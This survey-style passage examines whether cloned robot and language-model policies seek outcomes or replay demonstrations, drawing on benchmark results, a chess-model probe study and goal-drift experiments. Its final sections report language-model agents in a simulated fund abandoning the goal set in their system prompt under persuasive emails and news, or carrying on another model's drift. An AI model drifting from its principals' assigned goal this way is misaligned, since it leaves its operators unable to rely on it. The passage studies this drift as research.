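| Recovers from a small push | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Fails to recover from a small push | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Gets the cup to the shelf with the corridor blocked | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Fails with the corridor blocked | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Recovery from a small push barely changes the observer's belief, because it is common whether the arm is seeking an outcome or reproducing demonstrated behavior. It is only 1.33 times as likely under seeking as under reproduction. Success with the corridor blocked is less likely than recovery from a push, even for an outcome-seeking arm, but it is stronger evidence of seeking because it is twelve times as likely under seeking as under reproduction.

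Failure with the corridor blocked is weaker evidence than success. Finding a way around a box is difficult, so in this example an outcome-seeking arm would still fail 40% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability of seeking only to 0.30. One failed detour therefore doesn't prove that cloning produces only replay.

The result also depends on the probability the observer initially assigns to the arm seeking the outcome. An observer who started at only 0.1 would reach 0.57 after a successful detour, the same as the neutral observer after a small push.

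Repeating a weak test adds little evidence when the recoveries share a cause. An arm that springs back from a small push because of its motor controller will do so every time, so the second recovery is nearly certain once the first has happened. If ten such recoveries were independent under both hypotheses, they would multiply the odds by $1.33^{10}$, about 18, and bring a neutral observer to 0.95, but that calculation greatly overstates the evidence here. Ten different kinds of disturbance give much stronger evidence than ten repetitions of one.

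### A driving policy that returned to the road

CARLA is a simulator for developing self-driving systems. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small policy in CARLA by plain behavior cloning, on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot in two towns. The policy takes in a quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, speed readings and a list of points along the lane ahead, and outputs throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second.

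In Kieto's runs, the car drove for hours without a collision on roads with no other traffic. It sometimes left the lane or the road, then steered back into the lane and continued. Nobody had recorded demonstrations of these recoveries. Kieto later built a generator for recovery routes, but file dates show that it produced its data a week after the released policy. The training set also contained no DAgger corrections.

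The recordings did contain small corrections. To vary the routes, Kieto started each recording with the car up to 25 cm to the side of the lane's center and up to 3 degrees off the lane's heading, so each one begins with the autopilot straightening out. Kieto hypothesizes that these corrections generalized to much larger deviations, with help from the laser scans and the lane points.

Kieto acknowledges that the recoveries are only a "qualitative observation" from his own runs, with no count of how often the car recovered or failed to, no fixed set of routes and no retraining with other random seeds. He claims no mechanism for them.

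He proposes a protocol that would measure recovery properly, but has not yet run it:

1. Start the car 1, 2 or 3 meters to either side of the lane's center, pointing straight ahead or turned 15 or 30 degrees either way. This gives 30 combinations, with offsets up to 12 times and turns up to 10 times as large as any in the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive without help.
3. Count a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car gets to less than half a meter from the lane's center and less than 5 degrees from its direction, and stays there for one second.
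4. Report the recovery rate and the time to recover for each combination of offset and turn.

Requiring the car to stay in the lane excludes lucky crossings. At the autopilot's speed of 18 miles an hour, a car pointing 15 degrees across the lane passes through the one-meter band in about half a second, and its heading would disqualify it anyway. A curve is better than a single success rate because it shows how far beyond the recordings recovery extends. Twenty trials of each combination would take only about an hour of simulated driving.

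Even a curve that stayed high at 3 meters would not show that the policy seeks an outcome. The lane is both the demonstrated path and the place where the car ought to be, so returning to the path and seeking an outcome would produce the same movement. The lane points also make returning easier, because the simulator computes them from its own map and the car's exact position, starting at the lane position nearest to the car. A policy that has learned to steer toward the points will return to the road even if it doesn't represent a destination. The points may also lead the car into the wrong lane, since on a two-lane street a start 3 meters toward the middle can put it closer to the center of the oncoming lane.

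Kieto plans to remove the lane points, or add errors or delays to them, and see how the policy drives. The simulator drew some of the points on the road during recording, so he would also have to remove them from the camera images. A car parked across the lane would be a better test of outcome-seeking, because the policy would have to leave the demonstrated path on purpose. But the recordings contain no traffic, so a crash would be weak evidence against outcome-seeking.

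### Other explanations, and how to check them

The numbers in the Bayesian example hold only if nothing else explains the result. Five things commonly could.

**Recoveries in the training data.** If some recordings show a demonstrator going around a box, an arm that only reproduces will often do the same. If its chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.4, the neutral observer's probability that an arm is seeking the goal after a successful detour falls from 0.92 to 0.60. The experimenter should search all the training data for similar situations, including corrections from later rounds and small irregularities such as Kieto's starting offsets. A search of a large dataset may miss something, so a better control is to train several policies on different data and compare them. Kieto plans to train one with no starting offsets, one with the current offsets, and one with explicit recovery routes.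 If the policy without offsets recovered as well as the others, the offsets could not explain the recoveries.

An arm may reach for the cup's old position because of a perception failure. The camera may not show the new position, or the network may be unable to pick out a cup there. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2017) found a related effect in people. When the experimenters secretly shifted the image of people's fingers as they reached for an object's center of mass, people corrected the shift less completely if they were less certain where the center was, even though they had plenty of time. An incomplete correction can therefore come from uncertainty about the target. To control for this in a robot, the experimenter can have a person operate the arm using only the policy's camera images, at the policy's resolution. If the person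 can't find the cup, the policy's failure doesn't show whether it was seeking the cup. The experimenter should also confirm that the policy's commands change with the cup's position somewhere within the recorded range.

The cup arm executes each chunk of actions without taking a new observation, so it cannot respond to a push mid-chunk. The experimenter should therefore log when the policy takes each observation, time the disturbances relative to those moments, and score only the commands that follow the first observation after a disturbance. Shortening the executed chunk for the test is less satisfactory, because it can change how well the policy performs even without a disturbance. If the disturbance is a box in the corridor, the experimenter should place it well before the arm gets there, so that the arm does not hit it mid-chunk.

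An arm can return to its path without any correction from the policy, because its motors pull it there. A person's arm can behave similarly. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* shows in simulation that a limb can vary more in harmless directions than in harmful ones without any sensory feedback, if the muscles stiffen it appropriately in advance. So the selective pattern that Todorov and Jordan explained by feedback doesn't prove that feedback is present. Their analysis suggests a control experiment, because it separates the movement that commands cause from the movement that would happen anyway. The experimenter can record the commands from an undisturbed run, play them back while giving the arm the same push as in the test, and measure how far it returns. Only a return beyond that is due to the policy. If the policy runs in closed loop, it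 also helps to check whether its commands after a push differ from those in the matching undisturbed run.

An arm may seek the outcome but lack the skill to steer around a box, so the experimenter has to measure its ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with language models. If the experimenter teaches the skill by demonstrating detours in the same task, the arm's success could be mere reproduction of those demonstrations. A compromise is to demonstrate detours in a different task, such as carrying a book around a box to a table, and then test whether the arm uses the skill to get the cup to the shelf.

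This makes failure more informative and success less so. Suppose that after such training an outcome-seeking arm would get the cup past the box 90% of the time, and an arm that only reproduces would do so 20% of the time, by carrying over the movements it learned with the book. The neutral observer's probability of seeking would then fall to 0.11 after a failure and rise to 0.82 after a success, compared with 0.30 and 0.92 without the training. Leaving the detours out is therefore better if the experimenter mainly wants to detect outcome-seeking, and teaching them first is better for ruling it out.

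## What disturbance tests find in cloned robots

Kieto's car steered back into its lane, but he did not count how often it failed to. Other researchers have counted such failures, mostly with robot arms in simulation. An arm may fail a disturbance test because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, and that kind of failure reveals much more about what the arm seeks than a failure of skill or perception does.

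### Models that score above 90%

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes Libero-90. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. A policy that only replayed its training movements could get a nearly perfect score on this test, and several vision-language-action models score above 90%.

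Researchers changed the scenes to test whether the arm was replaying movements from its training. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing it was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before and grasped the salad dressing. These are descriptions of single runs, with no count of how often each result occurred.

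The benchmark changes one thing at a time and runs each task 50 times. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces its published scores for four groups of ten tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the groups, for the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, $\pi_0$, and $\pi_0$'s successor $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Model | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Different table | Objects swap places | New task in a familiar scene |
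|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0 | 97.3 | 68.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 90.5 | 90.5 | 38.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.0 | 95.8 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

The models do well when the demonstrated movement still works. That movement still puts a bottle in the basket when the bottle's color has changed but not its position. However, it picks up the wrong object when two objects have swapped places. Singh and Kanjilal interpret the scores this way, as do Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*.

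The results in the last column are less certain than they look. The benchmark's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. In normal use, the software therefore gives the policy the old instruction and checks whether it did the new task, so a policy that followed its instruction would score near zero. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each published model had received. They cite a re-run of $\pi_{0.5}$, posted in a discussion thread and not peer-reviewed, in which the model succeeded 4% of the time with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. That is still far below 97%, but it means that the model sometimes follows a new instruction in a familiar scene.

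The results for moved objects don't have this problem. LIBERO-PRO also has tests that shift only the object to be picked up, by 7 to 35 cm. When Singh and Kanjilal ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on them, it succeeded in all 200 runs without a shift, in about 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, and under 11% at 28 cm. A gripper that closed on the recorded spot would miss an object 14 cm away, so in most of those runs the arm must have been steering toward the object. The policy is therefore doing more than replaying trajectories, and it seems to have learned how people reach for things, but only near the places where they did so. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ come closer to pure replay, because neither succeeded beyond 14 cm when Zhou and colleagues tested them.

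### Moving the arm, the camera and the goal

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models that did best on the unchanged tasks, and the average drop for all ten.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | UniVLA | Average drop, ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | |
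| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 62.1 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 39.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 29.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 29.6 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 23.1 |

Moving the camera leaves the objects where they were, so the collapse in that row is a failure of perception, not evidence about goal-directedness. Changing the arm's starting pose is a more informative test because the objects, camera and instruction match the recordings, and the arm could finish the task by steering back to the demonstrated route. Success still fell by 60 points on average, so these models are bad even at returning to the demonstrated route, at least from displacements of this size. PARS is meant to remove this weakness by training a policy on false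 readings of its own joints.

Fei and colleagues also separated two kinds of layout change. Adding distracting objects made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success. These models had apparently learned the target's position better than its identity.

The models do use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every image, success fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. An arm that replayed one memorized sequence would not need either camera, although a black image is so unlike the training data that it could disrupt almost any network. The images seem to help the policy choose a learned movement and guide it over short distances.

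The clearest failure of goal-directedness came when researchers changed the goal. In a familiar scene, they replaced an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and changed the success check to match. Success dropped almost to zero. The arm tended to fetch the original object anyway and lifted it neatly, so it could evidently still see and grasp.

When OpenVLA-OFT received no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on tasks that involve fetching a named object. It fell substantially only on tasks with several stages.

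### Why cloning can teach a policy to ignore its instructions

Each recording contains many images and actions but only one instruction, and the images often make the instruction redundant. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, show how little a policy loses in training if it ignores the words. Write $H(a \mid v)$ for the remaining uncertainty about the action $a$ after seeing the image $v$, and $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for the uncertainty after also reading the instruction $\ell$. Then

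$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the extra log loss of the best policy that ignores the instruction. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If every scene in the data comes with only one instruction, both are zero.

Suppose the cup goes to the shelf in half of the recordings and to a tray in the other half, and the arm visibly heads for one of them after the first 25 of 500 steps. The uncertainty about the instruction is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, until then and close to zero afterwards, so it averages about 0.035 per step. Ignoring the instruction would raise a policy's average loss by at most that much, yet the policy would take the cup to the wrong place in half of its runs.

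The same arithmetic applies to the test of withdrawing an instruction mid-run. In these recordings the instruction stops mattering after step 25, so nothing in them teaches the policy to check it later. An arm that carries on after the withdrawal may have stopped using the instruction, so carrying on does not show that it is determined to fill the shelf.

Xu and colleagues propose training the policy in two stages. It first learns from images alone which movements are possible. That part is then fixed, and the policy learns to choose among those movements based on the instruction.

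### A policy that works like a lookup table

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, looked for replay directly by comparing a policy's output with its training data. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a real arm, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time and a gap in the middle of the workspace. The policy saw images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. To measure copying, they computed

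$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{output},\ \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\ \text{second nearest})}$$

where $d$ is the average distance between two sequences of movements, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the training sequences closest to the output. An exact copy scores 1, and a sequence halfway between the two scores 0.5.

With the cup at a training position, the score was close to 1. With the cup between training positions, the output closely matched one of the four neighboring movements, whereas a policy that had learned a general rule for reaching would have blended them. He and colleagues then added clutter, changed the lighting, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a photograph of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced training sequences, mostly the same one or two. In the photograph tests, the cup stood at a training position, and only the fixed camera's view was false.

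They concluded that the policy finds the training image most like the current one and recalls the movements that went with it. To test this, they built a lookup table that does only that. A small network converts the camera images and the gripper's pose into a list of numbers, a search finds the most similar entry among the training frames, and the arm executes the actions stored with it. On the 30 training positions, both the lookup table and the diffusion policy succeeded every time. The table needed 45.5 MB of memory and about 9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.3 GB and 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. A cruder table that compared images pixel by pixel succeeded 63% of the time.

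The lookup table is a useful comparison because its designers know that it contains no goal. If someone slid the cup from one recorded position to another, the table would match its next observation to a different entry, and the arm would reach for the new position. An observer might think the arm was pursuing the cup. So this experiment favors reproduction over outcome-seeking, but the policy reproduces short sequences of actions and selects each one using the current image. This is enough for the arm to return to its path whenever a disturbance leaves it somewhere that resembles a training image.

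The score measures resemblance to the training data, not success, and He and colleagues do not claim that the recalled movements were good. They tested one task with a small dataset and acknowledge that larger datasets may change the result. Their toy example suggests the same. They trained a network with about 9.5 million adjustable numbers to generate points on the outline of a star. After training on 20 points, it reproduced those points, and after training on 100,000, it filled in the whole outline. Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million adjustable numbers and are trained on 50 to 200 demonstrations, which puts them closer to the case where the network memorized its training data.

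### Counting recoveries on a low-cost arm

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, studied recovery on a real, inexpensive robot arm. They describe no deliberate pushes, but the SO-101's loose joints and imprecise motors cause errors on their own. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting blocks by color, packing snacks into a box, and putting a pen into a holder. Each policy attempted each task 20 times. ACT is a cloned policy with no language input, and the other three are vision-language-action models.

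| Policy | Success rate | Recovery opportunities | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Failed trials in which the arm carried on from a false state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.8% | 31 | 2 | 6.5% | 98% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 31 | 1 | 3.2% | 70% |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 39 | 8 | 20.5% | 62% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 56.3% | 26 | 8 | 30.8% | 46% |

An opportunity is any failure event during a trial. It counts as a recovery if the policy then restored a workable state and continued the task without help. These definitions leave room for judgment about which events count as failures. ACT failed all 20 color-sorting trials, yet the count for that task includes only 7 opportunities. The rates also cover different events for each policy, because each policy caused its own failures, and milder failures are easier to recover from.

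Because the samples are small, the true recovery rates are uncertain. $\pi_{0.5}$ recovered 8 times out of 26, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 50%. The range for Wall-X is 11% to 36%, so the data don't show which of the two recovers more often. The difference between $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA is more likely to be real.

Eleven of the 19 recoveries happened during snack packing. A snack that slips out of the gripper is usually still on the table, much as it was at the start, so a policy can pick it up by doing what the demonstrators did there. Path return is enough to explain such a recovery. Operators driving such an imprecise arm may also have dropped snacks and picked them up again while recording, in which case the policy was trained on examples of the recovery.

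The last column of the table is close to a count of replay. Yu and Qiu use this label when the policy continues as if an earlier step had worked, such as by "transporting" an object that it failed to grasp. They also found repeated, fruitless movements in more than 90% of each policy's failed trials. An arm that keeps grasping at a pen may be returning to the demonstrated path but lack the precision to finish. Yu and Qiu say that they assigned each failed trial a single main cause, but the percentages add up to far more than 100, so many trials must have received several labels. Apparently a policy can retry a grasp and then, in the same trial, move on as if it were holding the pen.

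### Holding the gripper open

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, tested a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy trained only on successful demonstrations, using simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In every run, they held the gripper open for 30 frames, about a second, just as it was about to grasp. The policy could still complete the task by trying the grasp again. They report results for ten tasks, in clean and randomized scenes.

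Average success fell from 27.4% to 15.0% in clean scenes and from 33.6% to 15.4% in randomized ones. Success barely changed on two of the ten tasks, pressing a stapler and opening a laptop, which seem to hardly need a grip. On the other eight, it fell much more, from 20% to 3.5% in clean scenes and from 26% to 4% in randomized ones, with four of the eight at zero in both.

The policy completed the eight tasks in a fifth to a quarter of undisturbed runs, and its success rate after one missed grasp was only about a sixth of that. Comparing the two rates roughly corrects for the policy's limited skill, but the comparison is imperfect because the arm may have knocked the object over or moved on while the gripper was stuck. The result is still hard to reconcile with outcome-seeking, since an arm that was trying to get hold of the object would often simply close its gripper again. It also counts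 against dependable path return, because an open gripper next to an object that it hasn't yet picked up is almost the state in which the demonstrated grasps began.

Liufu and colleagues attribute the failures to training only on successes, so they added recoveries to the training data. In simulation, a program caused errors such as slips and misaligned grasps, and a planner with full knowledge of the scene corrected them, which produced 6,392 recordings of recoveries. With this training, success under the same disturbance rose to 37% in clean scenes and 43% in randomized ones. All 20 task scores behind these averages are multiples of ten, which suggests fewer trials than the 50 per task that the protocol specifies. They say the method covers the kinds of failure in its training data and make no claim about new ones. The trained policy's second grasp therefore reproduces a correction it was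 trained on, like those that DAgger teaches.

A recording of a recovery begins with a mistake, so a policy that copies all of it also learns the mistake. When the researchers added such recordings unedited to the training data of a real robot folding towels, its success rate dropped from 40% to zero. Their method first trains the policy on the corrections alone, then on complete recordings in which every moment is labeled by how close it is to success. At run time, the policy always receives the label for the best moments. With four times the original amount of recovery data, the towel-folding policy succeeded 20% of the time under human disturbance without the labels and 70% with them. These rates come from small samples.

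In the same real-robot experiments, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 25% of ordinary trials across four tasks and in 20% of trials in which a person interfered. The small drop doesn't show that the policy is robust, because it failed most trials even without interference and so had few successes to lose.

### What happens when every object moves during training

In LIBERO's demonstrations, each object stands in nearly the same place every time, so a policy can learn the place instead of the object. Singh and Kanjilal removed this shortcut. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching or lifting, and linked each phase to the object it acts on. They then moved the objects to random places and moved the gripper's path with them:

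$$\tilde T_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde T_{\text{object}}\; T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\; T_{\text{gripper}}$$

Each $T$ describes a position and orientation, and a tilde marks the new layout. If a bottle moves 20 cm to the right and turns by 90 degrees, the approach to it moves and turns in the same way. A simulator checked every new recording, and the policy, RageVLA, was trained on the 132,610 that completed the task. RageVLA also receives a list of the objects in view with their estimated positions.

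The table compares it with $\pi_{0.5}$ when the object to be picked up is out of place. Each cell gives success rates for shifts along the two axes of the tabletop.

| Shift | $\pi_{0.5}$ | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% / 92.0% | 98.0% / 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% / 61.0% | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% / 18.5% | 90.5% / 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% / 7.0% | 86.5% / 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% / 0% | 44.5% / 26.0% |

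Half of the runs at 35 cm and a tenth of the runs at 28 cm along the second axis are impossible for any policy, for instance because the object is out of reach.

The researchers tested whether RageVLA was still replaying movements by giving it false object positions. They assigned each object on its list the position of another, but left the camera images correct. In LIBERO's original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that replayed memorized movements would have done well there even with a false list, so this is good evidence that the list controls what the arm does. The drop isn't evidence against outcome-seeking, because an arm seeking the bottle with false information about its position would also go to the wrong place. However, the arm seldom used the correct view from its wrist camera to fix the error.

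The policy's success with moved objects is not evidence of outcome-seeking either. After this training, a bottle in an unusual place is no longer off-distribution, and the policy reaches it with a human movement shifted to fit. A fair disturbance would have to change something the training never varied. Results on changed appearance give some idea of what to expect, since the training never changed the objects' colors or textures. RageVLA scored 72% there, against 96% for $\pi_{0.5}$. On the hardest group of tasks it scored 45%.

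Singh and Kanjilal did not test the varied data and the object list separately, so they cannot say how much each contributed. All their results come from simulation and a single training run.

### A model trained on results alone

Tang and colleagues trained a robot controller without demonstrations, starting from Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that reasons in text before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons, and outputs the next position for the gripper, and ordinary control software moves the gripper there. They trained the model with reinforcement learning in simulation, giving a reward of 1 if the task was complete at the end of the run and 0 otherwise. The controller has no demonstrated path to replay or return to, although it could still repeat movements that earned a reward.

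The model succeeded in 1.6% of LIBERO's standard runs before training and 74.4% after it. Its results on LIBERO-PRO show how a system trained for outcomes behaves under the same changes as the cloned systems.

| Change | $\pi_{0.5}$ (cloned) | RageVLA (cloned, varied data) | Reasoning model (rewards only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 74 |
| Objects swap places | 21 | 59 | 58 |
| New task in a familiar scene | 1 (26 in the re-run) | 52 | 57 |

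Tang and colleagues took the $\pi_{0.5}$ figures from the published scores, so the doubt about which instruction the model received also applies to their comparison. The reasoning model's advantage on new tasks is large even against 26%.

The two models show different kinds of failure. The reasoning model fails a quarter of the ordinary tasks but keeps most of its performance when the goal changes. $\pi_{0.5}$ completes almost all the ordinary tasks, but when the goal changes it often carries out the old task. It still does better than the reasoning model when the old movement works. When the instruction is reworded or the objects look different, $\pi_{0.5}$ scores about 96%, while the reasoning model averages about 67%. The reasoning model's results also rule out the possibility that the tasks with changed goals are too hard for any policy.

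RageVLA and the reasoning model score almost the same in the last two rows, but RageVLA trained with objects placed all over the table, while the reasoning model practiced only in LIBERO's own layouts. Swapped objects were therefore newer to the reasoning model, and its 58% is stronger evidence that the task, rather than a familiar arrangement, guides its movements.

Its reasoning seems to account for much of this. When Tang and colleagues cut the reasoning before each move from about 3,200 tokens (word fragments) to about 860, success on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. After further simulated practice on two tasks with a two-armed robot, the model also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had never controlled, compared with none without this practice. These experiments change the task or the robot before a run begins, so they measure aim and general skill, but not how often the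 model repairs a failed grasp or responds to a push during a run.

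## Recovery and drift in language-model agents

The controller that Tang and colleagues trained with rewards began as a language model, and language models begin as clones. Their first training consists of predicting the next token in text that people wrote. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. For a document with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, training minimizes

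$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This is the log loss that behavior cloning uses for any fixed set of actions, so the error bounds for discrete actions apply, with the length of the text as the horizon.

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its next input, as in Kääriäinen's sequence. A robot arm can undo a slip by moving back to where it was, but a language model cannot, because the slip stays in its *context*, the text it receives as input. The closest it can come to path return is to correct the mistake and then continue as it would have without the mistake. Human text probably contains few examples of this, because authors remove most of their mistakes before publishing.

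For a language model, an off-distribution state is a context containing errors or choices that it would not have produced itself, such as a failed command or a plan that another program began. Such a context may not look strange to the model, because its training text includes plenty of bad writing. A mistake may only suggest a worse author. *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, a blog post by Adam Karvonen, gives an example from GPT-3, an early language model. Asked "How do you sporgle a morgle?", it answered "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." In text from the internet, that answer is a more likely continuation than an objection. GPT-3 could object to nonsense when the prompt told it to reply "yo be real", so its answer did not show that it had failed to recognize the question as nonsense.

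Developers give the language models that now act as agents further training with examples of desired behavior, people's preferences between answers, and often rewards for completing tasks. When such an agent recovers from a mistake, we therefore cannot credit the recovery to imitation alone.

### A chess model that predicts weak play

Small chess-playing language models can be trained by nearly pure imitation. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models from scratch to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or any reward for winning. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It was not replaying whole games, since none of the 100 games sampled from it matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

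Karvonen tested a chess-playing language model against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. From the normal starting position, the model scored 69.6%, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7%. The drop looks like ordinary covariate shift. Random moves may leave one side clearly losing, but they should do so to each side about equally often, which would pull the score toward 50%, not below it.

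Another explanation is that the model is accurately predicting a bad player's moves, since people who open a game with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess. To check this, Karvonen trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell weak players from strong ones. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. On 4,000 games with random openings, Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of the players as weak.

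A probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. So he averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the activations while the model played. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Normal start | 20 random moves | 20 random moves, with the skill adjustment |
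|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 69.6 | 16.7 | 43.2 |
| 25 million parameters | 49.6 | 15.7 | 31.3 |

The adjustment recovered about half of the performance lost to the random moves. In games from the normal starting position, it raised the larger model's score only to 72.3%, so it mainly helped when the opening suggested a weak player. Karvonen's blog post leaves open why the adjustment didn't recover the rest. The model may generalize poorly to positions reached through random moves, or the adjustment may be too crude.

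A player who wants to win plays as well as possible from any position. With winning as the goal, and assuming that random play never wins, the larger model scores at most 0.96 on Everitt and colleagues' capability-adjusted measure from the normal start and at most 0.39 after the random moves. The drop showed that the model was playing as well as it predicted the player would, although in ordinary games it had looked like an agent trying to win. A robot policy cloned from recordings of both careful and clumsy operators could fail in the same way. After a fumble, it might move like the clumsy operators, even though it had learned how the careful ones recover.

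### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. They had language models manage a fund's shares in a simulated stock market. The *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emissions and profits conflicted in the simulation, so each purchase served one or the other. In each step, which represented a trading quarter, the agent read messages, looked up data, and bought or sold shares.

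Their main drift score compares how the agent spends its budget in a test run and in a baseline run without pressure. If it puts 80% of the budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all four.

In one setting, news articles and emails argued for the other goal but never directly told the agent to change. When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply in every model. Emails caused more drift when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by saying that pension funds needed its help, than when they demanded a change. Some of this drift may therefore come from another trained aim, helping whoever is writing, rather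 than from a lack of aims.

In another setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it drifted only slightly, by not selling all the old stocks. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at choosing new ones.

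Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. Most agents drifted much less when the profit phase was replaced with one equally long message that repeated a single token, so distance from the instructions was not enough to explain the drift. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's own turns with random strings, drift rose with the number of these turns. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier turns, as if the context were a set of demonstrations. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

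In another experiment, models continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over a record begun by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over from GPT-4o mini, it bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done when continuing its own records of up to 32 quarters. Again, most of the differences were not significant.

### Taking over a weaker agent's record

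Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made this takeover their main experiment and used newer models. With profit as the goal and 30 quarters of direct pressure, all the newer models stayed on course apart from minor fluctuations. Then each model continued for ten quarters from a record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The score at each moment was

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

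where $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts invested in stocks that fit the goal and stocks that don't. It is 0 if all the money is in the right place and 1 if it is all in the wrong place. Unlike the earlier score, it depends only on the current portfolio, so an agent that repairs the damage can get back to zero.

The takeover is a disturbance test that puts the agent in a state it would not have reached by itself. The agent holds the wrong stocks, and its context contains 30 quarters of another model's decisions presented as its own. The goal, tools and pressure stay the same, and the agent can recover by selling the wrong stocks. An agent that seeks profit should do so, while one that reproduces the pattern in its context should keep buying them.

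Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in text before acting usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it well.

Models had more trouble recovering from a longer record. GPT-4o mini first spent 32 quarters on a temporary emissions goal, then ten more in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Of the models that took over from there, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had bought.

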